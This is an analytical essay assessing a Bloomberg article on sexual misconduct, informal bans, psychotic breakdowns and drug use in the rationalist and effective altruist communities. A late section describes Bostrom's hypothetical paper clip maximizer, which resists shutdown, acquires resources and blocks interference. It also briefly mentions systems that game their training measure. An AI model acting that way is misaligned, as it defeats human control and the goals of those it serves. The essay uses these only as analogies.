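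Alexander accepted part of the blame. He had listed the ban on a public register on his blog, but the register disappeared when he took the blog down, and he admitted that he hadn't publicised the ban very well because he was trying not to destroy the man's reputation. Commenters disagreed about how public the ban had been. One insisted that neither this ban nor another, at a community centre for rationalists and effective altruists in Berkeley, was a secret. Another found that Alexander's register had listed the man by his first name and an initial, and that the only public trace of the Berkeley ban was a post objecting to it. A volunteer who ran meetups in a European city where the man later lived had not heard about any ban, and thought it misleading to call this one.

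An EA Forum commenter called the founder a "missing stair", after a house with a broken step that the residents have learned to jump over but forget to warn visitors about. People who knew about the founder could avoid him, but newcomers like Joseph were the least likely to know.

Some insiders also came to doubt that he should have been excluded at all. About a year before Bloomberg's article, a leader of CFAR publicly apologised for helping to ostracise him, which she now thought was unjust to him and harmful to the community. He had fiercely criticised the leaders of both movements, and she believed that resentment she had not been conscious of at the time had influenced what she said about him. She also no longer thought a community should protect adults from manipulative talkers by warning them off, and preferred to give people more information and let them choose. If there had to be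 a list of people to let into Slate Star Codex meetups, she wanted him on it.

The apology is about his arguments and his manner. The long passage that a commenter reposted doesn't mention sexual misconduct, so it shouldn't be read as clearing him of that. But someone first learning about the founder in 2022 could have heard from a senior and respected figure that his exclusion had been a mistake. One commenter on the EA Forum called this "the exact wrong direction". Another defended the principle that rationalists shouldn't ostracise people for speaking uncomfortable truths, but agreed that there were good reasons to keep him out of meetups.

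A commenter using a throwaway account wrote that the founder was still helping to give out grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk and related causes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had been closely involved with the fund for several years, replied that this was probably made up. Another commenter then posted an archived page from the fund's website that listed the founder in February 2022 among a large group of people with small budgets to award at their own discretion. The initial budget had been $200,000. Habryka apologised, checked an internal list, and found that the founder's name was no longer on it. He concluded that the founder no longer had the role. The commenter was therefore wrong about 2023, but Huet's critics could not easily have described the founder as fully excluded a year earlier.

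Habryka found the founder stressful and manipulative, knew many people who had had bad experiences with him, and did not want him in either community. But he had also learned a lot from talking to the founder, and thought the grant budget had been a reasonable gamble. He had not heard of any "credible allegations of sexual abuse". The only evidence he knew of was a pair of Twitter threads by one person, which contained other claims he thought very likely to be false. He said he might be missing something and would be glad for somebody else to investigate.

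Habryka may well have been missing something. The long reply under the same article had quoted a sexual assault allegation that TIME had reported a month earlier, from a woman who had once dated the man at Joseph's dinner. Habryka did not say whether he had weighed it, and she could be the person who wrote the threads. Either way, his reasons for wanting the founder at a distance had nothing to do with sexual misconduct. This weakens the rebuttal a little. Organisers had barred the founder, but the bans are not good evidence that the community listened to women who accused him, because some of the people who wanted him gone did not believe the accusations or did not know of them.

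### Bans without a central body

Much of this confusion arises because the community has no formal membership that anyone could revoke. *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* notes that no one owns "EA" as a brand and that anyone can call themselves part of the movement. The rationalists don't even have an equivalent of CEA.

A week after Bloomberg's article, Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist married to a member of CEA's community health team, compared the problem to one in contra dancing, a folk dance with hundreds of independent local groups. In *Decentralized Exclusion* (2023), he pointed out that anybody can host a dance, a rationality meetup or an EA dinner. If several people at his local dance reported very bad experiences with someone, the organisers would throw that person out, but they could still go on to harm people at other dances.

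Kaufman had nevertheless seen large, loose communities exclude someone completely. In those cases, the accusations were public and detailed enough for people to look into, and the behaviour was so clearly unacceptable that nearly everyone who did so agreed. In the burst of drama that follows, many people learn the story at once, and afterwards somebody will bring it up wherever the man appears. Dill's case meets both conditions, but the founder's met neither for most of this period, because the complaints about him were varied and mostly private, and the people who acted on them did so discreetly.

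A shared list of banned people is the obvious fix, but commenters on LessWrong found several reasons it is hard to make one. If strangers can add names, people will use the list to settle scores, but if they can't, it will miss most cases. An accusation without evidence convinces only people who already trust the accuser, and the evidence is often something a victim told one friend in confidence. A group that shares a list could also be sued for libel. One commenter thought it would probably be safe if it said only that it had banned a man, without giving reasons, and told only people with a real interest in knowing. It could lose that protection by sending the list too widely or relying on rumour. If this is right, a list sent to every meetup host would be the kind most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

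A central body is of limited help. In EA Forum comments on Bloomberg's article, readers brought up a researcher whom CEA had barred from its events after complaints about his behaviour towards women, and who had publicly apologised. His organisation had still received money in 2022 from the same fund that gave the founder a budget, and an EA careers service still listed it on its job board. Some commenters thought that three years was long enough and that he should be able to work, while others considered him a risk. They couldn't settle it because CEA had never published what he had done, so they argued about that instead.

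Private bans protect accusers, and they protect accused men from punishment out of proportion to what they did. But news of a ban usually travels through friends, which is how CatGoddess learned of the founder's. People without the right friends, such as a woman who has just moved to the Bay Area, don't get the warning.

### What the known cases can show about the unknown ones

Outsiders can't tell whether any of the remaining men in the article were excluded. The long reply's author was inclined to guess, from the cases of Dill and the founder, that some of the others had been banned too. But women may name a man more readily once the community has turned against him, as a commenter had warned in reply to CatGoddess.

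As a hypothetical example of how much this could distort the picture, suppose that ten women each complain about a man, and that the community acts against him in five cases and protects him in the other five. Four women in the first group feel safe enough to let a magazine print details that identify the man, but only one in the second group does. A reader who checks those five cases would find that the community acted in four of them and conclude that it gets things right 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

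In Bloomberg's article the same distortion probably arose for a different reason, since Joseph didn't agree to identify the founder. Readers recognised him because stories about him were already circulating, and those stories were presumably part of why organisers had barred him. Dill's case is easy to check because CFAR wrote thousands of words about its mistakes, but it did so only after the public outcry that got him banned. An organisation that quietly ignores a complaint leaves no such record. We would therefore expect most of the men outsiders can identify to have faced consequences, whether the community usually acts on complaints or hardly ever does.

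Another EA Forum commenter argued that the women whose cases look resolved were those who had been willing to risk their reputations and had raised enough alarm to force a response. Many others, the commenter said, would expect to fail and so not try. The commenter said it was easy to find misconduct that had gone largely unpunished, citing an EA organisation whose leaders faced allegations of abusive behaviour towards employees. The leaders denied the allegations, and four months later they still had funding and a friendly reception on the Forum. Someone replied that several people were investigating, but no governing body could force the organisation to do anything.

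None of this proves that the unidentified men escaped exclusion. Huet's selection of sources biases the article in the opposite direction, because a reporter looking into abuse will hear more from women whom their community failed than from those who were satisfied and moved on. The article presents Pang only as someone who wasn't helped by being believed, although she thought CEA had done a decent job. The two biases don't cancel out neatly, and no one knows how large either is. The researcher Joseph reported to the police could be an outcast or the head of a laboratory, and the two cases that outsiders can check barely help in guessing which.

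## What did the article report about psychosis and drugs, and what caused the breakdowns?

Huet's account of mental breakdowns is easier to check than most of what she reported about the accused men, because her main source, Jessica Taylor, had already told the story twice, at length and under her own name. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. According to Huet, Taylor's job sometimes involved "imagining extreme AI torture scenarios", the worst suffering that an AI might inflict on people, and her small team believed that they "might make God" but might also get it wrong and destroy everything. In 2017 she spent three weeks in hospital with delusions that she was "intrinsically evil" and had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers. Huet mentioned that Taylor had taken psychedelics for therapeutic reasons, but gave more space to Taylor's view that the job had blurred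 the line between nightmare scenarios and real life.

### Taylor's own account

In October 2021 a former member of Leverage Research, a neighbouring group with its own plan to save the world, published an account of the psychological harm she had suffered there. Taylor (2021) responded in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Commenters argued about what had caused Taylor's breakdown, and two months later she answered them in a much longer post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). An infohazard is information that people consider dangerous to know or spread.

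Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later she took a psychedelic in Berkeley, lost a night's sleep, went to a family gathering anyway, and lost two more nights of sleep. Then she began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week, while she grew so afraid of harming people that at times she could not move. Her parents then took her to hospital. She spent one to two weeks in intensive psychiatric care and another two in a halfway house. She was severely depressed for months afterward, and four years later she still had not fully recovered.

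Huet made a small error in reporting that Taylor spent three weeks in hospital, which is roughly the total of two stays. It matters more that Huet introduced Taylor as a MIRI employee and went straight from the job to the hospital, without saying that Taylor had left months earlier or had just gone three nights without sleep. Stress can outlast a job, so the gap doesn't rule out MIRI's work as a cause. But a reader who knows about the trip and the sleepless nights will be less inclined to think that the work alone caused her breakdown.

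The phrase about torture scenarios is also stronger in Bloomberg than in its source. *Occupational Infohazards* now has "thinking about" where Huet's quotation has "imagining". A commenter asked whether anyone at MIRI had told Taylor to picture such outcomes in graphic detail. She answered that nobody had, but that the research itself implied doing so. She also softened a passage about imagining herself creating the worst possible AI.

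Taylor remembers Nate Soares, her boss at MIRI, drawing a graph of how good the future would be depending on how well an AI had been given human values. On the graph, an AI that had barely any of those values would leave a future worth about nothing. One that came close to the right values could be much worse, because it might understand that conscious life matters and keep people alive, but get everything else about their lives wrong. Only an AI with almost exactly the right values would produce a good future. Soares replied that he had mentioned "hellscapes" rarely, usually because someone else had brought them up, and that he did not worry about them much.

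Taylor, Huet's chief example of someone who broke down over fear of an AI apocalypse, said frightening ideas of this kind were "not the main problem". She said the main problem was having them in her head while being unable, most of the time, to talk about them. Huet wrote a good deal about the ideas but almost nothing about the secrecy. Huet also didn't mention that Taylor thought human-level AI was further away than MIRI's leaders did.

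Taylor thought that ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too, and that working at MIRI had been good for her career on the whole. She did not regret turning down a job at Google to go there.

### Other episodes and two deaths

Huet wrote that Taylor's breakdown "wasn't an isolated incident" and that several people around her had similar psychotic episodes. The claim comes from Taylor, who counted at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it more briefly. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail.

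Taylor, an insider, made this count from memory, but her sharpest critic, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, accepted most of her account. He disagreed with her about what caused the breakdowns, but agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, all in the same broad part of the rationalists' social network.

When Bloomberg's article came out, CatGoddess, the EA Forum commenter who had complained about its missing dates, wrote that to their knowledge no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. A second commenter pointed out that the article dates Taylor's to 2017, less than six years earlier. They also quoted Taylor's statement that at least two former MIRI employees, neither of whom had much to do with the circle that Alexander blamed, had experienced psychosis in the past few years. A third commenter thought it mattered that these were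 former employees, since MIRI was presumably no longer a major part of their lives.

CatGoddess's claim can be true only if "MIRI researcher" means someone employed there at the time of the breakdown. Counting only current staff is a poor method because people whose health is failing often leave a job before the crisis, so the count will miss many of the cases that matter. Taylor was already having trouble at work before she left, and Soares wrote that he would at some point have fired her if her research had not recovered. But the evidence about the other two is weak. Taylor had only heard about them, and she didn't say what work they did or how long after leaving they fell ill.

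Huet also reported two suicides, one in 2018 and one in 2021. Her wording suggests that both people had psychotic episodes like Taylor's. In her first post, Taylor lists the deaths separately from the psychiatric cases and associates them with scrupulosity, an excessive fear of doing wrong, and with attempts at mental self-improvement. She dates the later of the two deaths she discusses to 2020, so either one of the dates is wrong or Huet meant somebody else. Both people had links to the Zizians, a small group that had broken away from the rationalists and regarded CFAR as corrupt.

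Taylor thought that people had avoided looking into these deaths, partly because they treated the circumstances as infohazards, and she believed they would have done the same if she had died. A commenter replied that most people dislike discussing suicide and that this was enough to explain the silence. Taylor's account of one death came from a single person under a promise of secrecy, and another reader noted that it had no independent source. Suicide rarely has one cause, and nothing in these accounts justifies counting either death as harm caused by fear of AI.

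### Debugging and jailbreaking

Huet wrote that rationalists at house parties spent time "debugging" each other, a confrontational style of interrogation that was supposed to lead to more rational thoughts. Sometimes they went further and tried to "jailbreak" their minds, using tools that included psychedelics, to become more influential or "agentic".

Debugging was close to the centre of the community. Taylor describes it as part of a general self-improvement effort that used techniques from CFAR's workshops and took up much of her social life. In 2016 or 2017, she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. CFAR's head later told her that some people had this plan, but people usually accepted others who did not want to change.

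Taylor did not think most of the techniques were bad, and said she had learned a lot from observing her own mind. She worried about who got to debug whom. Senior people could tell a junior colleague that she was being "defensive" but would not have accepted the same remark from her. Taylor had also heard that at CFAR these conversations got mixed up with disputes over who should stay in the organisation. Therapists hold power over their patients too, but they normally don't treat people they work or live with, so a patient doesn't expect a weakness she has admitted to come up when somebody decides about her job. In this scene, nearly everyone worked or lived with nearly everyone else.

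Jailbreaking was a fringe practice. *Occupational Infohazards* attributes the term mainly to the Zizians, who used it to mean freeing oneself from social conditioning and acting on one's own values. Taylor's friends used similar language about "breaking" people so that they would see things they were refusing to see. Many of those involved were by then in open conflict with MIRI and CFAR, as one EA Forum reader objected after the article appeared. Huet presented both practices as habits of people who gathered around the employees of MIRI and CFAR. These people did share a social world, but a breakaway group's experiment carries very different risks from a CFAR exercise, and the organisations had much less control over it.

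### Three roles for drugs

The article mentions drugs in three contexts. Taylor used psychedelics as therapy, other people took them to experiment on their own minds, and Dill's accusers say he used drugs to pressure them into sexual situations they did not want. The first two involve adults risking their own health, while the third is an allegation of harm to others. A reader who remembers only that drugs were common in the scene will probably judge Taylor too harshly and Dill's alleged conduct too leniently.

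The word "therapeutic" also needs qualifying. Taylor wrote that she had been trying to fix several deep mental problems at once, which in hindsight was "overly ambitious". She describes a trip in Berkeley during which people talked about leaving civilisation and about identities as cover stories, and she mentions no clinic or therapist. Her account is closer to Huet's second category than to the supervised trials she cites in defence of psychedelics.

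It is uncertain how common such drug use was. Taylor inferred that it was common because a friend who taught at some CFAR events said that CFAR could not legally recommend a certain psychedelic, "but...". She no longer remembers how the sentence ended. The friend was not a CFAR employee, and half a sentence is weak evidence of what CFAR wanted, although it does suggest that the subject was familiar.

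### Five explanations

People have proposed at least five causes for the breakdowns, and several of them could have been at work in the same person.

| Explanation | Who argued for it | What we would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of an AI catastrophe | Huet, mostly by emphasis | Cases wherever people hold the belief strongly |
| Secrecy and pressure at work | Taylor | Cases mainly among MIRI's staff, after the secrecy began |
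| Psychedelics and lost sleep | Taylor in part; another patient about their own case | Breakdowns within days of drug use or sleepless nights |
| The influence of one informal circle | Alexander, at first | Cases among people close to the circle, whatever their job |
| Prior vulnerability | Some commenters, alongside other causes | A few people fall ill while most in the same conditions stay well |

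Fear of AI is a poor main explanation for the breakdowns. By Taylor's account, most people around MIRI and CFAR never had a psychotic break, though many of them expected disaster sooner than she did. The cases she and Alexander discuss are also concentrated in a few years and one part of a social network, although people in many other places held the same belief.

The fear does help explain what her delusions were about. Taylor believed that she might have started a third world war and was creating hell. But people in a psychosis tend to build delusions from whatever was already on their minds, so we can't tell from the theme what set the illness off. She was also terrified of herself, not of a machine. That fits her memory of a growing sense at MIRI that other people could not make AI safe and that it was uniquely her job. A friend who talked to her around this time recalled her worrying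 that almost any action might be wrong because it might hurt someone, and thought this idea helped keep her anxiety going. If so, the belief contributed to her breakdown, more through guilt and sleeplessness than through fear of death.

Taylor's preferred explanation is secrecy. She says that in 2017 MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project would then have to reveal that it existed. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI might arrive, because they thought open discussion among rationalists could bring it sooner. She asked whether it was any surprise that she came to believe she could destroy the world with subtle movements of her mind, after being told for more than a year that a blog post might help destroy it.

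In a long reply, Soares said he found many of Taylor's claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". As he remembered it, some researchers had wanted privacy for their projects, this led to a long discussion of how much to keep private, and he had mostly tried to get everyone back to work. He was confident he had never told anyone not to talk to anyone else. Taylor had also written that he told her the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already out there, and encouraged her to work out how to assemble them herself. Soares said the first part was an exasperated remark in an argument about how confident anyone could be that such AI was far off. He said the second was probably a standard exercise in which researchers try to sketch a program for a safe AI to find out where they get stuck.

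Taylor accepted some of this and corrected her post, but she still remembered hearing the secrecy policy presented at a meeting as coming from above, and complaining about it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule that some researchers wanted for their own convenience could still leave a frightened colleague with nobody to talk to. Soares also said he had known at the time that Taylor felt pressure to adopt his outlook, and that his attempts to relieve it had failed.

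Both had reasons to slant their accounts. Soares was defending his own management. Taylor admitted that she wanted to protect a friend from blame and had probably written in a more lawyerly way because of it. Friends had helped edit her post, and she said she could not have written the paragraph at the top herself. That paragraph says that MIRI "coerced" her into its outlook and that she had reason to fear for her life. The fear came partly from a rumour, which she heard through someone outside MIRI, that people at its predecessor had once discussed killing AI researchers, though she would have bet strongly against anything like that happening to her.

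The secrecy at MIRI could explain Taylor's distress and perhaps that of the two other former employees. But it can't explain the whole cluster of breakdowns, even if every detail about the secrecy is right, because several of the people affected had never worked at MIRI. Another person, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, wrote that Taylor's experience was very unlike their own, but that this did not make hers false.

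The timing points to drugs and lost sleep. Taylor took a psychedelic, stopped sleeping, and was hallucinating within days. She acknowledges that sleep loss is a common cause of psychosis and played a part in hers. Another person who had been psychotic named "very casual drug use" as the main contributor. But a third had a psychotic episode after refusing a suggestion to try psychedelics, so drugs are unlikely to account for every case. Taylor had also taken psychedelics before without, as far as she reports, losing touch with reality, and she took them that autumn because she was already unwell. She says that before the break she had most of the symptoms people report after leaving a cult, so it is unclear what first made her unwell.

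### The argument over one circle

Alexander's explanation got the most attention. In a reply to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he added as important context that Taylor had belonged, and perhaps still did, to an informal circle around an outspoken critic of MIRI and CFAR. According to Alexander, people in this circle learned to see ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt, took psychedelics, regarded borderline psychosis as a sign of progress and distrusted psychiatrists. He thought most, perhaps all, of the people in the cluster had been involved with either this circle or the Zizians. He said he didn't have hard evidence for every point.

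LessWrong's readers seem to have found this persuasive. By the time Taylor wrote her second post, the score of her first had fallen from above +200 to +61, while Alexander's comment had reached +382. Some people told her that leaving out the circle had been misleading.

Taylor's answer in *Occupational Infohazards* is strongest where it deals with particular cases. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew the critic well said he was not the main cause. A third had become fixated on him but had hardly ever spoken to him. In a private message written while Taylor was ill, the critic asked about her breakdown and said, "We really don't want this happening so frequently", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he saw psychosis as success. The friends who decided she needed a psychiatric hospital were in touch with him at the time. She spoke to him for less than an hour that week.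 He did suggest a sleep medication that turned out to make her psychosis worse, and one reader thought this deserved more weight than she gave it.

Her own list of causes was less convincing. It has more than 20 names, including Soares, Yudkowsky, Alexander, Carl Jung, the Buddha and Jesus Christ. Alexander is on it because he wrote a novel with a disturbing chapter about hell. The list may be an honest record of what was on her mind, but it includes so many people she knew or had read that it doesn't show which of them mattered. She tentatively guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more than the critic, and that the general situation mattered more than any one person.

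Taylor also found it odd that rationalists who had been congratulating themselves on not being like Leverage were now saying that a man could make people psychotic by talking to them, in one case through an intermediary. Leverage's members had feared that people could plant harmful "mental objects" in one another. Alexander agreed that this was awkward, but said that anyone who believes cults exist has to accept that some people can influence others in ways that ordinary reasoning doesn't easily undo.

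Alexander soon retreated from the strongest version of his claim. After talking to the critic, who denied the charge, he wrote that the critic might not have been a central member of the group where the breakdowns occurred, though he still suspected that the critic's ideas had spread through it. After more research, he said that he generally agreed with Taylor's facts but not with many of her interpretations, and that the critic's ideas and psychedelics may have contributed to her problems but were not the only cause. By the time Huet wrote, the two main opponents were much closer to agreement. Her account of Taylor's case mentions neither the group nor the dispute about it.

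The circle may also have attracted people who were already at risk. Some commenters said that the critic sought out people with mild traits like those found in relatives of people with schizophrenia, and one who knew him said he thought such people had unusual intellectual strengths. Taylor says she has such traits herself, judging by online tests. A circle that attracts vulnerable people will have more breakdowns than the people around it even if it does nothing to cause them, and the same is true of any workplace that recruits people for their willingness to take strange ideas seriously.

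That doesn't make the surroundings harmless. Taylor had thought of herself as fairly resilient. When a reader asked what share of intellectually curious graduate students would suffer as she had in the same environment, she guessed 30 per cent, which is probably too high if it means psychosis. Soares said he had since learned that talking freely about enormous disasters might trigger psychotic episodes in predisposed people. He considered this a much better reason to be careful than the one people used to give him, that such talk would embarrass the field.

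A vulnerable person who loses three nights' sleep after a psychedelic trip could become psychotic in almost any job. But by Taylor's account, the work and the people around it had distressed her enough that she took the drug in the way she did, and had caused the guilt that preoccupied her once she was ill. Huet's statement that AI researchers believed stress was "contributing" to psychotic breaks is defensible on these facts. She claims more than they support when she describes Taylor's case, moving from torture scenarios to the hospital in a few sentences.

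### Distress short of psychosis

Far more people in these communities have been unhappy than psychotic. Yudkowsky has written that, in his experience, thinking about how soon human-level AI might arrive is "not great for one's mental health", and that he worried other people might cope with it less well than he did. Taylor, who still considers AI a long-term danger, believes that many people are frightening themselves over a mistaken deadline, and that this is bad for their health.

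Effective altruists had a similar problem, which they call the "misery trap" of endless giving, before most of them thought much about AI. If a few dollars could protect a child from malaria, anything a person buys for pleasure starts to look like a choice to leave a child unprotected, and there is no obvious point at which she has given enough. Julia Wise, who later handled Pang's complaint at CEA, has described crying over a candy apple her boyfriend bought her, because the money could have gone to someone who needed it more. She kept giving, but she and her partner decided how much they would donate and kept it separate from their own spending money, so she no longer had to weigh a stranger's life against every small purchase.

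## Does expecting an AI catastrophe make a group more prone to abuse?

Huet argues that if humanity's survival depends on a small number of researchers, what one of them did to a woman he was dating can seem too minor to interrupt the work. Julia Wise made the same kind of comparison when she cried over a candy apple, weighing a small pleasure against a stranger's life, but the sacrifice she was considering was her own.

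Huet suggested five ways in which expecting a catastrophe could lead to abuse or help it go unpunished, though she never set them out as steps in an argument. Misconduct can look minor next to extinction. People may protect anyone they think the mission needs. Members may give up friends, careers and savings outside the group, and come to depend on it. Those who are confident in their own reasoning may feel less bound by ordinary moral rules. Doubters may stay quiet out of deference to high-status members. Some of these would make abuse more common, while others would mainly affect what happens after a woman complains, and most of the testimony is about complaints.

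The best later evidence comes from inside the community. In August 2025 the magazine Asterisk published Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, based on interviews with ten people who had been associated with small groups in or near the rationalist scene, and with others who remembered its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These ties make the essay unusually candid, though hardly detached. It mainly covers the Zizians, Leverage Research, and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill.

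### Weighing a complaint against extinction

Two women, Joseph and the anonymous accuser, told Huet that people around them had weighed misconduct against the threat from AI. If their accounts are accurate, expecting an AI catastrophe can serve as an excuse for misconduct, but two accounts are too few to tell how often it does. The people who reasoned this way might also have found another excuse, as Shen's mediator did.

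Several of Brennan's interviewees considered consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, one of the riskier ideas to take seriously. One said that "something, something dead babies" can justify an awful lot. But an interviewee who knew the Zizians' circle thought enormous stakes could also make people obsess over whether they are bad, because every action takes on great meaning. Small matters would then seem huge, and huge matters about as big as small ones. Taylor's breakdown and Wise's tears both fit this, and neither woman had become indifferent to harm. So believing the stakes are enormous seems able to make people either callous or painfully scrupulous. Huet's argument about abuse relies on the callousness, though she also reported Taylor's guilt.

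The most common objection to the excuse, made by several EA Forum readers, is that a man who assaults colleagues damages AI safety. Suppose he does the work of two ordinary researchers, but two women leave the field because of him and a third hears the story and never applies. Even someone who cared only about research output should want him gone. One woman who works in AI wrote on LessWrong that reactions to Huet's article had made her want to leave the forum, and that this was how women get driven out of AI.

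This shows that protecting him is a mistake, but it is an easy one to make, because his papers are visible, nobody can count the applications that never arrived, and the people comparing the two are often his friends. A rare researcher may also be so productive that the comparison really does favour him. Anyone who thinks the community should still act against him needs a rule that doesn't depend on the comparison. Brennan recommends "ethical injunctions", which are things a person should not do even when there seems to be a very good argument for doing them.

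### People the mission seems to need

The evidence that the community protected valuable people is better, because some of it is in writing rather than recalled from conversations. CFAR's committee described Dill as "an important community hub and driver" who was aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy. But this statement came from only one committee, and CFAR later disowned it.

Dill was not an AI researcher, and the committee praised his energy and his place in the community more than anything he had done about AI. According to Brennan's interviewees, he convinced some people that he was an extraordinary genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. A follower who believed this, and who judged actions by their consequences, could conclude that almost any amount of her time, money or emotional energy was worth spending on his recovery, even if he had not yet achieved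 anything.

A community that is trying to save the world will be more open than a chess club to the claim that someone would be very hard to replace. But people in Hollywood, the arts and universities believe this about some of their colleagues too, and studios have protected producers and universities have protected professors without expecting a catastrophe. One woman who had been in effective altruism as a teenager recommended a book about institutional abuse in Hollywood and the arts to EA Forum readers because she saw similar patterns there: men who controlled capital, work that ran into private life, and people who risked a lot by speaking up.

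### Friends, careers and savings

Yuan's account is the main testimony that the belief makes people dependent. He began spending time with rationalists in 2013, while he was studying for a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley. He left his degree, gave up on saving for retirement and drifted away from old friends who were not devoting all their time to preventing annihilation. These choices make some sense if the world has 20 years left, but they leave a person with less money, fewer qualifications and fewer people outside the group to ask for advice.

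Yuan also told Huet that you can "manipulate people into doing all sorts of crazy stuff" by convincing them it will help prevent the end of the world. That comes closer to explaining abuse than anything else he said, but it's a general remark with no example. None of the women in the article says she gave up her savings or her outside friends because of AI. Several describe a scene where employers, friends and possible partners were the same people, which would trap even someone who had never thought about AI.

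Brennan shows more clearly how people can become dependent on a group. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly socialised and dated within the group, which also handled their meals, transport and mail. Leverage helped when someone had a mental health crisis, too. This support looked compassionate, and some of it was, but some people who left found themselves helpless outside the group. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that the same organisation can be very good for one person and very bad for another. One of the main differences is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. This would also explain why a female AI alignment researcher could truthfully write on LessWrong that she had never encountered anything close to sexual misconduct in the community, while Joseph described several bad experiences there.

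Commitment doesn't always end badly. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He used to tell himself each morning that the future of the observable universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. Blume shared Yuan's sense of urgency and depended heavily on his housemates, who used that dependence to help him.

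### Trusting yourself, then trusting someone else

Huet says many rationalists considered ordinary moral codes obsolete. In their slang, these were the codes of "NPCs", or non-player characters, the townspeople in a video game who have only a couple of lines. Her main example was one man, the founder at Joseph's dinner. The partnered men who lectured Gopalakrishnan on monogamy were also using an argument to overcome her reluctance, although polyamory between willing adults harms no one.

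Brennan's interviewees took the problem more seriously than Huet's critics did, and most of them insisted that their groups' beliefs were central to what went wrong. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it. They also admire agency, even when it means breaking rules. Someone who has both traits and believes a false theory can do a lot of damage. Brennan doesn't want rationalists to give up either trait, because the same habits led them to sensible views on Covid-19 while many others were still saying that masks didn't work.

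In Brennan's account, most of the beliefs that did damage were not about AI. Dill taught his followers that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and that men act mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. One interviewee thought this outlook did more harm than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long afterwards to trust anyone. At Leverage, the trouble began with a theory of psychology, and some researchers ended up fighting each other with occult rituals. If these accounts are right, Huet was correct that ideas mattered but probably put too much weight on the expectation of an AI catastrophe.

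Her remaining explanation is deference, which seems to contradict this picture of people who trust only their own reasoning. Hesketh-Rowe, the former head of CEA, told her that nobody thinks about it explicitly, but people are drawn to agree with those who can put them "in the cool kids group". Anyone who didn't see why AI mattered worried that they weren't smart enough. Hesketh-Rowe left CEA in 2019 and came to believe effective altruists were showing a kind of herd mentality.

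Taylor told Brennan that rationalists think society is badly wrong about important things, so they stop trusting its experts. Some of them, Taylor said, then find that they can't do any better alone and look for someone who seems even more right. They end up outsourcing their thinking to a person whom no university or professional body has ever checked.

But Hesketh-Rowe was describing how people choose research priorities, and did not mention complaints of abuse in the article. Brennan notes that effective altruists defer a lot, and that on its own this leads to badly thought-out opinions about charities, not violent crime. Deference becomes dangerous when somebody exploits it. If a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would ask several others to talk to the objector. Three of them might tell Dill he was wrong, and he would then send only the fourth. The objector heard one calm friend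 taking Dill's side and never learned about the other three. Deference did not protect Dill outside his camp. People across the community shouted at CFAR until it changed its mind.

Hesketh-Rowe was chief operating officer of Leverage Research when Huet quoted her. She may still be right about CEA, and seeing two organisations may have helped her understand herd behaviour. But readers would have had a fuller picture if they had known that people who had been at Leverage were making worse complaints about it than she was making about CEA.

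### The paper clip comparison

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paper clip maximizer, a hypothetical, very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would try to stay switched on, because stopping would mean fewer paper clips. It would also try to get more metal and energy and to prevent interference. It would have nothing against people, but they might switch it off, and they contain atoms it could use. The argument is meant to show that a harmless goal can have terrible results if a powerful system cares about nothing else, even if nobody involved has any malice.

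Huet ended her article by comparing AI safety researchers to the AI they fear, one that pursues a single goal, such as making paper clips, regardless of the harm. Few of them, she wrote, seem to notice how far their subculture is "mimicking that tunnel vision". She predicted that the harm already done won't matter to them because they will be thinking only of saving the world.

The comparison to a paper clip maximizer fits the bystanders in some of the women's stories, who bore the women no ill will but thought they had something more important to attend to. It doesn't fit the accused men, because a maximizer pursues its goal for its own sake, and Huet's "opportunists" used the apocalypse as a pretext for getting sex. Men who do that have too little interest in saving the world. Even the bystanders fit the comparison poorly if the EA Forum's arithmetic is right, because people who cared only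 about the mission would have removed anyone who was driving researchers away.

Another idea from AI research fits Dill's case better. A system trained to score well on some measure may learn to raise its score without doing what its trainers wanted. CFAR's committee was impressed by agency and heroic responsibility, and Dill's favourite stories about himself displayed both.

Huet wrote that the abuse does not make AI safety any less important. She is right, because how dangerous AI is does not depend on how AI researchers treat women. Some of her defenders and critics argued as though answering one question would settle the other.

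### Would the explanation need an unusual amount of abuse?

One LessWrong reader argued that if rationalists and effective altruists are no worse than the population they come from, it makes no sense to explain their behaviour by tunnel vision about AI. Huet wrote that abuse was "distressingly common", and most of her argument presupposes that it was more common than elsewhere, but she did not compare it with the rate anywhere else.

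The objection weakens the claim that the belief produces more abuse, but it does less to weaken the claim that the belief makes people handle abuse badly. Another reader gave the example of the Catholic Church, where officials covered up the abuse of children partly to protect the Church's reputation. It would be reasonable to ask why they did so even if priests abused children no more often than other men. The belief could also increase abuse while something else about the community, such as shyness among its men, kept the total down. But anyone whose theory predicts an effect that nobody has found could make the same kind of argument, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

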